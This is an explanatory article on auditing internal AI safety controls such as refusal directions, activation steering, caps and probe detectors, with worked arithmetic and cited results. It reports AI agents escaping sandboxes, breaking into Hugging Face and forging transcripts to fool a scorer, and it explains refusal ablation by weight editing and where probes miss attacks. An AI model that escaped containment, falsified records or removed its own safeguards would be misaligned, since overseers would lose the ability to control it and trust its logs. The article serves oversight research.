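# Auditing the internal control mechanisms of AI models

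## What internal controls are and what an audit of them must show

An internal control is a mechanism that restricts or directs an AI model by reading or changing the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer. Examples include a learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests and a small detector that reads those numbers and raises an alarm. Software or people enforce external limits from outside the model, for example by running it in a sandbox without internet access or requiring it to get permission before deleting a file. Auditing an internal control means establishing, with evidence that others can check, that the control exists and does what its owner claims.

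*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute that draws on interviews with 25 experts, found that developers had begun to use the simplest internal detectors in production. More advanced ways of examining a model's internals were still experimental and too immature for broad safety-critical use.

### How a model turns text into activations

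Software first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of numbers, thousands long in a large model. Each vector passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, each layer has two main parts. Attention adds information from earlier tokens to a token's vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. In "The vase fell and it broke", attention can add information about the vase to the vector for "it".

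Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and for that reason, *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, researchers speak of a residual stream: the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) gives the step from layer ℓ to the next as

r(ℓ + 1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where r(ℓ) is the token's vector when it reaches layer ℓ, and the other two terms are the outputs of attention and the MLP. After the last layer, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, a final step turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, the software picks one token, and the computation runs again with that token added to the text.

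An activation is the content of the residual stream at one layer for one token. An 80-layer model processing 1,000 tokens computes 80,000 activations, too many for a person to read by eye.

Because the layers add to a common vector, a component's output can influence any later component, even one many layers on, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. This helps an auditor, since a detector at a later layer may still pick up information from an early one. But a reading at layer 20 captures only what the layers up to that point have contributed, and later layers may change the outcome. The equation is also a simplification, because real layers normalise the vector and perform other steps that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists.

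### A concept as a direction

An activation with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The geometry is the same with thousands of numbers, though nobody can draw it. Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. The further an activation extends along one of these directions, the more strongly the concept is present. The projection measures how far it extends.

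Suppose a model has an activation h = (3, 1), and researchers have found a direction v = (0.6, 0.8) that tracks whether a request is dangerous. Because v is a unit direction, meaning its length is 1 (0.6² + 0.8² = 1), the projection of h onto v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If the developer has set an alarm threshold of 2, this activation triggers the alarm. An activation of (3, 0) would have a projection of 1.8 and would not trigger it.

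The 2.6 is a control signal, the measurable quantity through which an internal control works. The quite different activation (1, 2.5) also has a projection of 2.6, and in a space of thousands of dimensions, countless different internal states share any given reading. The threshold means little outside the model it was chosen for. *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how chat models come to talk about themselves, put the typical size of an activation at roughly 2 in a Llama model, 12 in a Qwen model and 50 in a Gemma model. An alarm set at 2 could hardly ever sound in the Llama model and might sound constantly in the Gemma model. The vector v is also an estimate computed from a set of examples, and other examples would have shifted it.

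### Three kinds of internal control

Training produces some internal controls without anyone designing them. Refusal is the standard example. Developers train a model on examples of declining harmful requests, and the tendency is stored somewhere in its weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, rather than in a line of code that an engineer can point to. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction mediates refusal in language models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which cites that result, studied models that write by filling in blanks and found that interfering with their activations could substantially alter safety behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* distinguishes a component (a place where computation happens, such as one attention head) from a feature (a variable that the activations represent) and a circuit (the features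 and the paths that connect them). Describing a learned refusal may require all three.

Developers and researchers can also add a control while the model runs by steering it, which means adding, removing or bounding a direction in its activations. Steering uses a stored vector and code that applies it, so an auditor can more easily establish that the control exists. But the code is part of the software that runs the model, so an auditor who received only the weights would not find it.

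Detectors monitor a model without changing anything inside it. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on activations that produces a score, and a high score triggers some action elsewhere. The vector v with its threshold of 2 is a simple probe. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire built probes on an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning a training reward by cheating at the task. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI described a monitoring system on 29 October 2026 in which probes do the first screening, an AI reviewer examines what they flag, and an agent investigates whatever the reviewer finds suspicious.

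A reasonable test of whether a limit is external is whether it still holds with a different model. A sandbox passes because it blocks a forbidden connection whatever the model's activations are. A detector passes only in part. Its measurement depends entirely on the model, including the choice of layer, but a score such as 2.6 doesn't block anything by itself. Something outside the model has to act on the score, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) names two possibilities, automated safeguards and human review. A detector can therefore fail in either the measurement or the response, and evidence about one doesn't show whether the other works.

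People draw the boundary of internal controls differently. The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* distinguishes white-box control, which observes or modifies activations, from black-box control, which watches external behaviour, including the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before or between its actions). By that definition, a monitor that reads the chain of thought is not an internal control. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) instead separates monitors, which notice problems, from sandboxes and blocking interventions, which stop them. A probe that automatically cuts off an answer belongs in both groups.

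### Five questions for an audit

No settled standard lays down what an auditor has to establish. The US standards body NIST found no validated methodologies, agreed metrics or standardised processes for monitoring AI systems in production, as Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, reports. Five questions nonetheless follow from how internal controls work:

1. Does the control exist?
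2. Does it cause the behaviour that its owner claims for it?
3. Does it cover the cases that matter?
4. Was it running at the time?
5. Can the reader trust the record?

monika_j and Hobbhahn, who write about evaluations by Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation, ask for something close to this. Among their proposed claims are that monitors run across all internal deployments, that they would detect a rogue one, and that there are grounds to trust the monitors themselves.

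Good behaviour does not show even that an internal control exists. A model may refuse a dangerous request for many internal reasons, and *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that methods that work on outputs cannot confirm the reasons behind them. To show that a control exists, an auditor has to find its signal inside the model.

Finding a signal in a model's activations does not show that the signal affects what the model writes. *As a Language Model* used probes to show that the activations carried a "disclaimer voice", the way a chat model reminds users that it is only a model. The paper marked this result as correlational and tested causation separately by steering, which pushes the activations in a chosen direction. In the Qwen model, a random direction of matching size lowered disclaimers by 25 points. The real direction raised them, so it had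 an effect of its own. Still, the random result suggests that pushing a model's activations in almost any direction can change what it writes, so a change in behaviour is not enough to show that the chosen direction is the right one.

An audit of a detector must show that its signal rises when the misconduct occurs and that this rise causes the response. It does not need to show that the signal causes the misconduct.

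A control may work as its owner claims and still miss the risk the auditor is concerned about. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed probes against misuse. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of recent papers, reports that Anthropic's performed strongly when testers tried to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither system addresses misbehavior that the model itself initiates, and Google DeepMind's examines only inputs, so it misses problems that first appear in the model's output. OpenAI's largest training runs and the internal traffic of its coding agent, Codex, skip the probe stage and go straight to the AI reviewer, so an auditor could not credit the probes with monitoring them.

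Testing can only partly answer the question of coverage. As OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment*, developers can't put a model in every possible environment, so they rely on proxies. These proxies can mislead in unexpected directions. For example, OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests.

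A control that can detect a failure may not be running when the failure happens. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later wrote that the chain-of-thought monitor it had in use by the time of its report would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running during the incident. Henry (2026) emphasizes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that it was not running. OpenAI has since replayed the recorded activity through its expanded system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is decent evidence that the system can detect this one incident, but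 it cannot show that a monitor was running then or on any later date. To show that, an auditor would want evidence like the September case in the same article, in which a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a human responder began work three minutes later.

A control can also be off because somebody deliberately disabled it. *Rogue AI agents* describes an AI Security Institute evaluation in which an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project while the provider's cyber classifiers were turned off. This is evidence of how the model behaves, but it does not show whether the classifiers would have caught the attempt.

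A record may be false even when the recording never fails. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The agents had expected a scorer to read the transcripts and had researched ways to forge, edit or delete them. According to Henry's account of METR's findings, roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful forgery, all of it small, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better attempts. An accurate record also doesn't show that a control works, because a developer could be logging projections onto a direction that has nothing to do with danger.

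### Inspecting, logging and verifying

Inspecting, logging and verifying are easy to confuse, and a developer can offer one when an auditor needs another. In the two-number example, inspecting means looking at h and v and seeing that the projection is 2.6. Logging means storing the 2.6 with the time, token, layer and model version. Verifying means that someone who doubts the figure can test it, for instance by running the recorded input through the same model and checking that h is again (3, 1). A log that holds only the score is little help with verification, because an h of (1, 2.5) would also give 2.6.

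Sengupta and colleagues want models built with "audit hooks", points in the system that produce immutable logs and let an outside auditor trace an output to the computation behind it. An immutable log entry can't be changed later, but it can still be wrong from the start. Someone can also give a persuasive but untested account of what the entry means, a danger Sengupta and colleagues call "explanation theater".

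*SteerCheck* (2026), an audit of how reliable activation steering is, comes closer to verification. The project fixed its pass criteria in advance, locked its data and kept append-only records. It also released scripts that regenerate three of its tables and a figure in under a minute on an ordinary processor, without the model's weights. But the scripts start from stored activations, so they check only the calculations after that point. Checking that those activations came from the stated model requires access to the model. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not either.

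An outside party can sometimes verify a company's claims about a model without inspecting it. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* asks companies to publish independently verified figures on how much step-by-step computation their models can do without leaving a readable trace. The verifier would not have to see the architecture, because it might be enough to interview employees and give them a channel for reporting false figures. The reliability of this method would depend on how freely employees can speak.

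Who does the checking matters as much as the method. An internal reviewer may be able to rerun the model, question the engineers and read the serving code, but works for the company whose claim is under review. An outside reviewer is independent but can usually examine much less. Embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working within a developer's premises or systems on agreed terms, aim to combine independence with access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessor organisations in November 2026.

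An assessor who works inside a company can still depend on it to confirm findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms under which Apollo Research may publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

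## Controls that change a model's activations

A steering control changes the activation one layer produces before the next layer receives it. The change is usually a line or two of arithmetic, which helps an auditor because someone else can redo the calculation and compare the results. The earlier example, with h = (3, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and a projection of 2.6, can show each operation in full.

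### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest operation adds a multiple of a vector:

h' = h + αv

The number α (alpha) is the strength of the push. With α = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (4.2, 2.6) and its projection rises from 2.6 to 4.6. With α = −1, it becomes (2.4, 0.2) and the projection falls to 1.6. Because v has length 1, the projection always changes by α. If a log records the projection just before and just after the operation, a reader can check the claimed strength by subtraction.

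Setting α takes trial and error. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, warn that a strong push can make the text incoherent and a weak one may do nothing. They searched for suitable strengths and layers by hand. They also computed a separate vector for each layer, so steering at layers 15 to 20 uses six vectors. An auditor therefore needs the vectors, the layers, α, the token positions where the code applies the push and, as with an alarm threshold, the typical size of the model's activations.

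Removing a direction means subtracting whatever part of the activation lies along it:

h' = h − (h·v)v

The projection h·v is 2.6. Multiplying it by v gives (1.56, 2.08), and subtracting that from (3, 1) leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection onto v is zero. Researchers call this operation ablation, and auditors can use it to test whether a direction affects behaviour.

Anyone who knows α and v can undo an addition by subtracting αv, but removal erases the strength of the original signal. An activation of (3.6, 1.8), with a projection of 3.6, also ends up at (1.44, −1.08) after removal, so the original projection can't be recovered from the result alone. A useful log therefore has to keep the projection measured before removal. A projection of zero after removal also holds only at that layer, because later layers can put the component back.

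### Refusal, a control with no file

A developer who steers a model has a vector to hand over. For a learned refusal, an auditor has to find one.

The standard method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found a direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Erasing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones.

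To find such a direction, an auditor runs two sets of prompts through the model, one that it refuses and one that it answers. The auditor records each prompt's activation at a chosen layer and token, averages each set, and subtracts:

r = mean(h for refused prompts) − mean(h for answered prompts)

If the activations average (4, 4) on refused prompts and (1, 0) on answered ones, the difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), the v of the running example. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses this method and checks the result by adding the direction where the model had complied and removing it where the model had refused.

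Two competent auditors could follow this method and get different vectors, because the result depends on where they read the activation and which prompts they compare. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* reads the activation at the last token of the prompt in a Qwen model, but at the fifth token from the end in a Llama model. If the refused prompts are harmful and the answered ones harmless, the vector reflects harmfulness as well as refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) partly avoids this by comparing harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it complied with. An auditor can't reproduce a developer's "refusal direction" unless the developer reports the prompts, layer and token position.

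A model may also have more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6 (angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing too much. Ablating one direction left other components of refusal in place.

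These results are compatible with the 2024 finding, because a single direction can control refusal without being the only one that does. Someone who wants to break the control needs only that direction, but an auditor checking whether it covers every category needs to find the others too, and there may be many. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) in which families containing infinitely many directions could mediate refusal. It also describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a harmfulness direction from a refusal direction. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. An auditor who logged both signals could spot that combination.

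Arditi and colleagues also disabled refusal before the model runs, by making a small edit to its weights. This was simpler and more efficient than retraining. Such an edit leaves no steering code to inspect and no operation to log, so an auditor would have to compare the weights with a trusted earlier copy or test whether the model still refuses.

### Capping a projection

A cap leaves an activation alone unless its projection passes a limit. To hold the projection at or below 2, the code computes

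h' = h − max(h·v − 2, 0)v

For h = (3, 1), the excess is 0.6, and subtracting 0.6v gives (2.64, 0.52), which has a projection of 2. The activation (3, 0) has a projection of 1.8, so it is unchanged. Replacing "max" with "min" turns the ceiling into a floor, which raises projections below 2 to 2 and leaves those above 2 unchanged.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a floor to stop chat models from drifting out of character. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, such as a jester or a ghost, while answering 240 questions. They averaged the activations over the responses for each role, then subtracted the mean of the averages for full role-play from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour. The result, the Assistant Axis, points from role-play towards the model's usual assistant behaviour.

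In simulated conversations, the projection onto this axis stayed high while the models helped with code or writing, and fell during therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The user's latest message predicted most of the variation in the next response's projection (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), so a log of the projection would be much easier to interpret alongside the messages.

A low reading only weakly predicts harmful answers. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 2,750 different opening turns and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The projection in the first turn correlated with harmful answers in the second at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The axis measures distance from the model's usual character, and some other characters are harmless. Prompting the model to play an angel moved it about as far from the assistant as prompting it to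 play a demon, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

The researchers collected 912,000 responses and set the floor at the 25th percentile of the responses' projections. They applied it at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80, because they found that a useful effect required several layers at once. Against jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a harmful persona, the floor cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. These jailbreaks had originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third of them would still work after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the settings by comparing many on these same measures, which probably makes the result look a little better than it is.

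An auditor could inspect the axis and the floor for each layer. A log of the corrections would be long, since in Llama the floor can trigger up to 8,000 times in a 500-token answer. Many corrections would not indicate a problem, because the floor is set at about the 25th percentile, which is also where the average ordinary response falls. The size of each correction would be more useful to a reviewer than the fact that one occurred. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models trained to reason at length, and they list putting the method into production as an open challenge.

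*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) later found that a floor set in English did not suit the other languages it tested. The study rebuilt the axis in 31 languages for the same Qwen model. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Noise explains little of this, since two separate English runs had a similarity of 0.969 and two Swahili runs 0.886. The model's ordinary state was above the English floor only in English. In the other 30 languages, the floor would push on the model even when it was behaving normally, and it would push hardest in the languages with the least text online.

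So the same vector and limit act as a different control in Swahili than in English. An auditor who examined the stored files and tested them only in English would have no reason to suspect this. Yoo and colleagues measured the projections but did not run the capped model, so it is unknown whether the extra pushing makes Swahili answers safer or worse. They did test plain addition against a persona jailbreak in nine languages. Pushing towards the assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51% to 23%, and pushing away raised it to 58%. Pushing away along a language's own axis raised the rate by 2.1 percentage points more than pushing away along the English axis, a small but consistent difference. All the prompts were machine-translated, and no person checked them.

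### Steering only when a condition holds

Adding a refusal vector to every activation makes a model refuse everything, including harmless questions. Conditional steering adds a second direction, c, that acts as a switch:

h' = h + αv if h·c > θ, and otherwise h' = h

Suppose c = (1, 0) and the threshold θ (theta) is 2.5. The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 3 onto c, so the code steers it. The activation (1, 2.5) still has a projection of 2.6 onto v, but its projection onto c is only 1, so the code does not steer it.

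Lee and colleagues built a system of this kind. To make the condition vector for harmful requests, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts by machine and paired each with a harmless one. An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold and whether the score had to be above or below that threshold. On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that the search had not seen, steering raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% in a Qwen model and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 2.2% in the Qwen model and from 1.0% to 2.4% in Hermes 2 Pro.

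Conditional steering is the easiest steering control to audit because it makes an explicit decision that can be logged. With this control, Hermes 2 Pro still answered about one in six harmful prompts. A record of the condition score would show whether the steering failed to activate or activated but failed to prevent the answer, which are faults that need different repairs.

A careless auditor could miss several details. The system's score is the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c, so the activation's size doesn't affect it. In its basic form, the score also ignores sign, so an activation that points directly away from c scores as high as one that points along it. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 and a rule that fires when the score is *below* 0.048. Reversing the comparison makes the system steer the prompts it previously left alone, so changing one character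 in the settings could add refusals to harmless requests and leave harmful ones unsteered. Reversing the sign of the refusal vector suppresses refusal instead of inducing it. Once the condition fires, steering continues for the rest of the answer, so an auditor who finds it active at token 400 may have to look back as far as token 12 to find the trigger.

Developers can combine conditions, for example by making the model refuse if a prompt resembles either hate speech or a request for a legal opinion. Each condition may have its own layer and threshold. Lee and colleagues found that rules for suppressing refusal in some categories could weaken rules for inducing it in others, so testing each rule alone would not show how the whole set behaves.

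### Controllers that learn when to switch

In all the methods so far, a person decides what each vector is for. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained a second network, which they call a metacontroller, to work out both the interventions and when to change them. They wanted to make reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, more efficient. The design is interesting for auditing because it produces a short code for what the controller is doing and a number that marks each change.

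The models were small and were tested in two simple settings. In one, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid had to visit coloured cells in a given order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", had to do the same while controlling its eight joints. The researchers first trained a base model to predict the next move of agents that were already good at these tasks. The training data had no labels for the colour an agent was heading for. The researchers then froze the base model's weights and inserted the metacontroller at its middle layer.

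At each time step t, the metacontroller does the following:

1. It reads the activation e(t), a list of 256 numbers, along with a running summary of earlier activations.
2. An encoder proposes a new code, a list of eight numbers, by sampling from a probability distribution.
3. A switching unit produces a gate value β(t) between 0 and 1, which blends the proposal with the previous code: z(t) = β(t) × proposal + (1 − β(t)) × z(t − 1).
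4. A decoder turns z(t) into a matrix U(t), and the software changes the activation to e(t) + U(t)e(t).

A gate value near 0 keeps the old code, and a value near 1 replaces it. The matrix U makes the change depend on the activation, whereas plain addition adds the same vector every time. Removing a direction v is the special case of this update where U = −vvᵀ, which has rank one. In the grid world, the researchers limited U to rank 16, so every change it makes lies in a 16-dimensional subspace of the 256-dimensional space. For the ant, they did not restrict its rank.

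The switching unit was not explicitly trained to behave like a switch, but after training its values were nearly always close to 0 or 1. The jumps to 1 coincided with the agent's turns from one coloured target to the next. The researchers describe this match as essentially perfect in the ant setting.

They also tested whether the codes caused behaviour. They collected codes that had been active when the ant reached a given colour, then inserted them partway through runs in new layouts. Inserting a "go to blue" code raised the rate of reaching blue from 23% to 36%. In a harder test, the ant had to go straight from one colour to another in an order absent from its training data, and inserting the right code raised success from 10% to 24%. The codes clearly have an effect, but they failed most of the time in both tests.

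The main experiment gave a reward only for completing a long sequence. In the grid world, this meant 12 colours, after training on sequences of six. The base model, choosing its moves one at a time, would complete such a sequence about once in a million attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. Kobayashi and colleagues instead trained a new network to choose codes, keeping the decoder and switching unit fixed. This reached a high success rate, while none of the alternatives they tried succeeded within a million episodes. One alternative forced the controller to switch at every step, and its failure suggests that keeping the same code for several steps was essential.

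The codes and switching times might serve as an audit log. Eight numbers and a gate value take far less storage than 256 activations, and there is nothing new to record while the gate stays at zero. The decoder always produces the same matrix from the same code, so anyone with the decoder, the code and the activation could recompute exactly what the controller did to the model. The switching unit also uses only past information, so its record would be available while the agent was running.

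It is harder to determine what the codes mean. The researchers labeled a code "go to blue" after watching where the ant went, and a code that leads to blue 36% of the time is poor evidence of where the agent will go next. During the first stage of training, the encoder sees the whole sequence, including future steps. A live system can't see those steps, so it has to get its codes another way, and an auditor would need to know how.

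When the researchers trained the base model and metacontroller together, the switching times no longer matched the agent's targets. In most settings, the metacontroller switched once at the very start and never again, so a log would show a single plan while the agent pursued one target after another. A routine update to the base model might cause the same problem without any visible error, so an auditor would have to repeat the comparison with known targets after each update.

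On this evidence, switching times look like a promising way for a reviewer to choose which moments in a long run to examine. The codes reliably record the controller's interventions, but they are a poor guide to the agent's aims, which also depend on the base model. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution about their results because the setting was so controlled, and they leave the use of metacontrollers in large language models to future work.

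### How much control a few interventions give

With any of these methods, an auditor could confirm that the vector, layer and strength match the documentation and still not know how well the control works. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. It defines a control as a small set of sites inside the model, each with a direction and a strength, and adds these vectors while the model runs. Two algorithms choose the sites, up to eight in the main comparisons. Both estimate how much each candidate site would change the output, add the most useful ones in turn and refit the strengths. Driver-OMP looks for the best fit to the requested change, while Coverage-Driver looks for sites that help across many prompts.

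Zhang tested this on four behaviours. GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, was tested on identifying who receives something in a sentence and, separately, on shifting between positive and negative sentiment. Qwen3-4B was tested on multiple-choice questions in the humanities and STEM, and Qwen3-1.7B on refusing or accepting instructions. Many of the experiments compared "matched" directions, which came from the pair of examples being tested, with "averaged" directions, which came from training examples and stayed fixed. Matched directions require knowing the desired activation, so a deployed control would normally have only averaged ones.

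The evaluation has six axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Selected results |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Whether the output gets close to the target at the normal strength | New multiple-choice questions and sentiment, with Coverage-Driver: 8 of 8 runs pass with matched directions, 0 of 8 with averaged ones. Refusal: 0 of 8 with either |
| Signed reversal | Whether the opposite push moves the output back | Multiple choice, all methods: 44 of 48 with matched directions, 0 of 48 with averaged ones. Refusal: none |
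| Dose response | Whether the output moves steadily as the strength rises | Refusal: steady in all 48 curves. STEM with averaged directions: half the curves rise and half fall |
| Feedback controllability | Whether adjusting the overall strength can reach a series of targets | Multiple choice with Coverage-Driver: 93 of 96 targets with matched directions, 15 of 96 with averaged ones |
| Off-target preservation | Whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same | Multiple choice and sentiment: no run passes. Refusal: 4 of 8 pass on average change with Driver-OMP, none with the other methods |
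| Held-out reuse | Whether the control works on new prompts | Multiple choice with Driver-OMP: about 99% of the effect with refitted strengths, about 2% with everything frozen |

The results for averaged directions are discouraging. The model reached 15 targets in the feedback test, but it had already met nine of them before any steering. In STEM, increasing the strength pushed the output the wrong way in half the runs, so an auditor could not tell from a logged strength of 2 whether the control had helped or hurt. Sentiment was a partial exception. Fixed interventions recovered about 94% of the average effect on new prompts, though this varied widely between runs.

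Refusal is the case closest to a real safety control. The refusal score rose smoothly with strength in every run, but no run reached the target at the normal strength or passed the reversal test. An auditor who saw only the smooth rise would overestimate how well the control works.

The chosen sites carried over to new questions (99% on held-out reuse), but the complete intervention did not (2%). This matters for anyone who certifies a control once and expects the certification to last, because approving a list of sites gives little assurance about the strengths and directions that someone later attaches to them.

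Zhang calls the experiments exploratory, and they are small. Each refusal run used 20 pairs of instructions, half for fitting and half for testing, and measured how strongly the model favoured refusal words before it had written an answer. The multiple-choice and refusal versions left out the full framework's penalty for disturbing other behaviour, so the poor preservation results don't show how the complete method would perform. At this stage, the six axes are more useful to an auditor than the particular scores, because a developer could report them for any of the controls below.

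| Control | Vector or matrix | Layer | Strength | Condition or gate | Reading worth logging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned refusal | Nothing separable; the auditor estimates a direction from prompts | The auditor's choice | None stored | None stored | Projection onto the estimated direction |
| Removal by editing the weights | Nothing separable; only a comparison with the original weights shows it | None stored | None stored | None | None from the edit itself |
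| Addition | v | One or more | α | None | Projection before and after |
| Removal at run time | v | One or more | Equal to the projection | None | Projection before removal |
| Capping | v for each layer | A block of layers | Varies with the excess or shortfall | Limit for each layer | Projection before, and size of the correction |
| Conditional steering | v and c | One for the check, others for the push | α | Threshold and direction of comparison | Condition score, and the token at which steering began |
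| Metacontroller | U, which the decoder generates from a code | Middle layer | Contained in U | Gate β | Code z and gate value at each step |
| Sparse internal control | A direction for each site | Set by each site | One for each site, plus an overall dose | None | Dose, and projection at each site |

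## Detectors that read activations and raise an alarm

The detectors that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have described are all probes. A probe has a one-line formula and takes little computation, but it is harder to establish what it catches and how often it is wrong.

### Training a probe

A developer starts with texts that people or another AI model have labelled, for example 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless. The developer runs each text through the model, stores the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the activation. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the formula is

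score = σ(w·h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in the activation h, and b is a constant. The logit is w·h + b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the logit to a value between 0 and 1.

The earlier alarm, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and a threshold of 2, has this form when w = 2v = (1.2, 1.6) and b = −4. The activation (3, 1) then has a logit of 3.6 + 1.6 − 4 = 1.2 and a score of 0.77. The activation (3, 0) has a logit of −0.4 and a score of 0.40. The score passes 0.5 exactly when the projection passes 2, so either threshold gives the same alarm.

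Training adjusts w and b to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a dangerous text and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one. A score of 0.77 gives a penalty of 0.26 if the text is dangerous and 1.46 if it is harmless, and the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. Training sets usually contain a much higher proportion of dangerous texts than real traffic does, and the score reflects the training mix, so a score of 0.77 does not mean a 77% chance of danger in real use.

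### From many scores to one decision

A probe outputs a logit for every token, but raising an alarm requires one decision for the whole text. Combining the logits is called pooling, and the choice of pooling method matters a great deal.

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful request ten tokens long, and a probe's logit is 5 on those ten tokens and −1 on the rest. The mean is −0.94, so a probe that averages the logits raises no alarm. The maximum is 5, so a probe that takes the maximum raises an alarm, but it would also raise one for a harmless prompt with a single stray token at 5. A third method averages the logits over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. This gives 5 for the harmful request and only −0.4 for the stray token.

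Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced this problem at Google on a much larger scale. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using activations from one layer near the middle of the model. The ordinary long prompts in their tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. For the long attacks, they placed a harmful request before, after or inside similar code. They trained most of the probes on short texts only, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive.

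The table compares four of these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to judge the same texts.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 47.56% | 6.18% |
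| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 43.39% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum at run time | 1.88% | 43.97% | 8.35% | 0.0% | 2.70% | 3.94% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 42.46% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 20.65% | 2.04% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily in its average, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks. When the researchers trained a probe the same way but took the maximum instead of the average at run time, it missed none of them and raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts. An auditor who has a probe's weights but not its pooling code therefore can't tell which of these two detectors is running.

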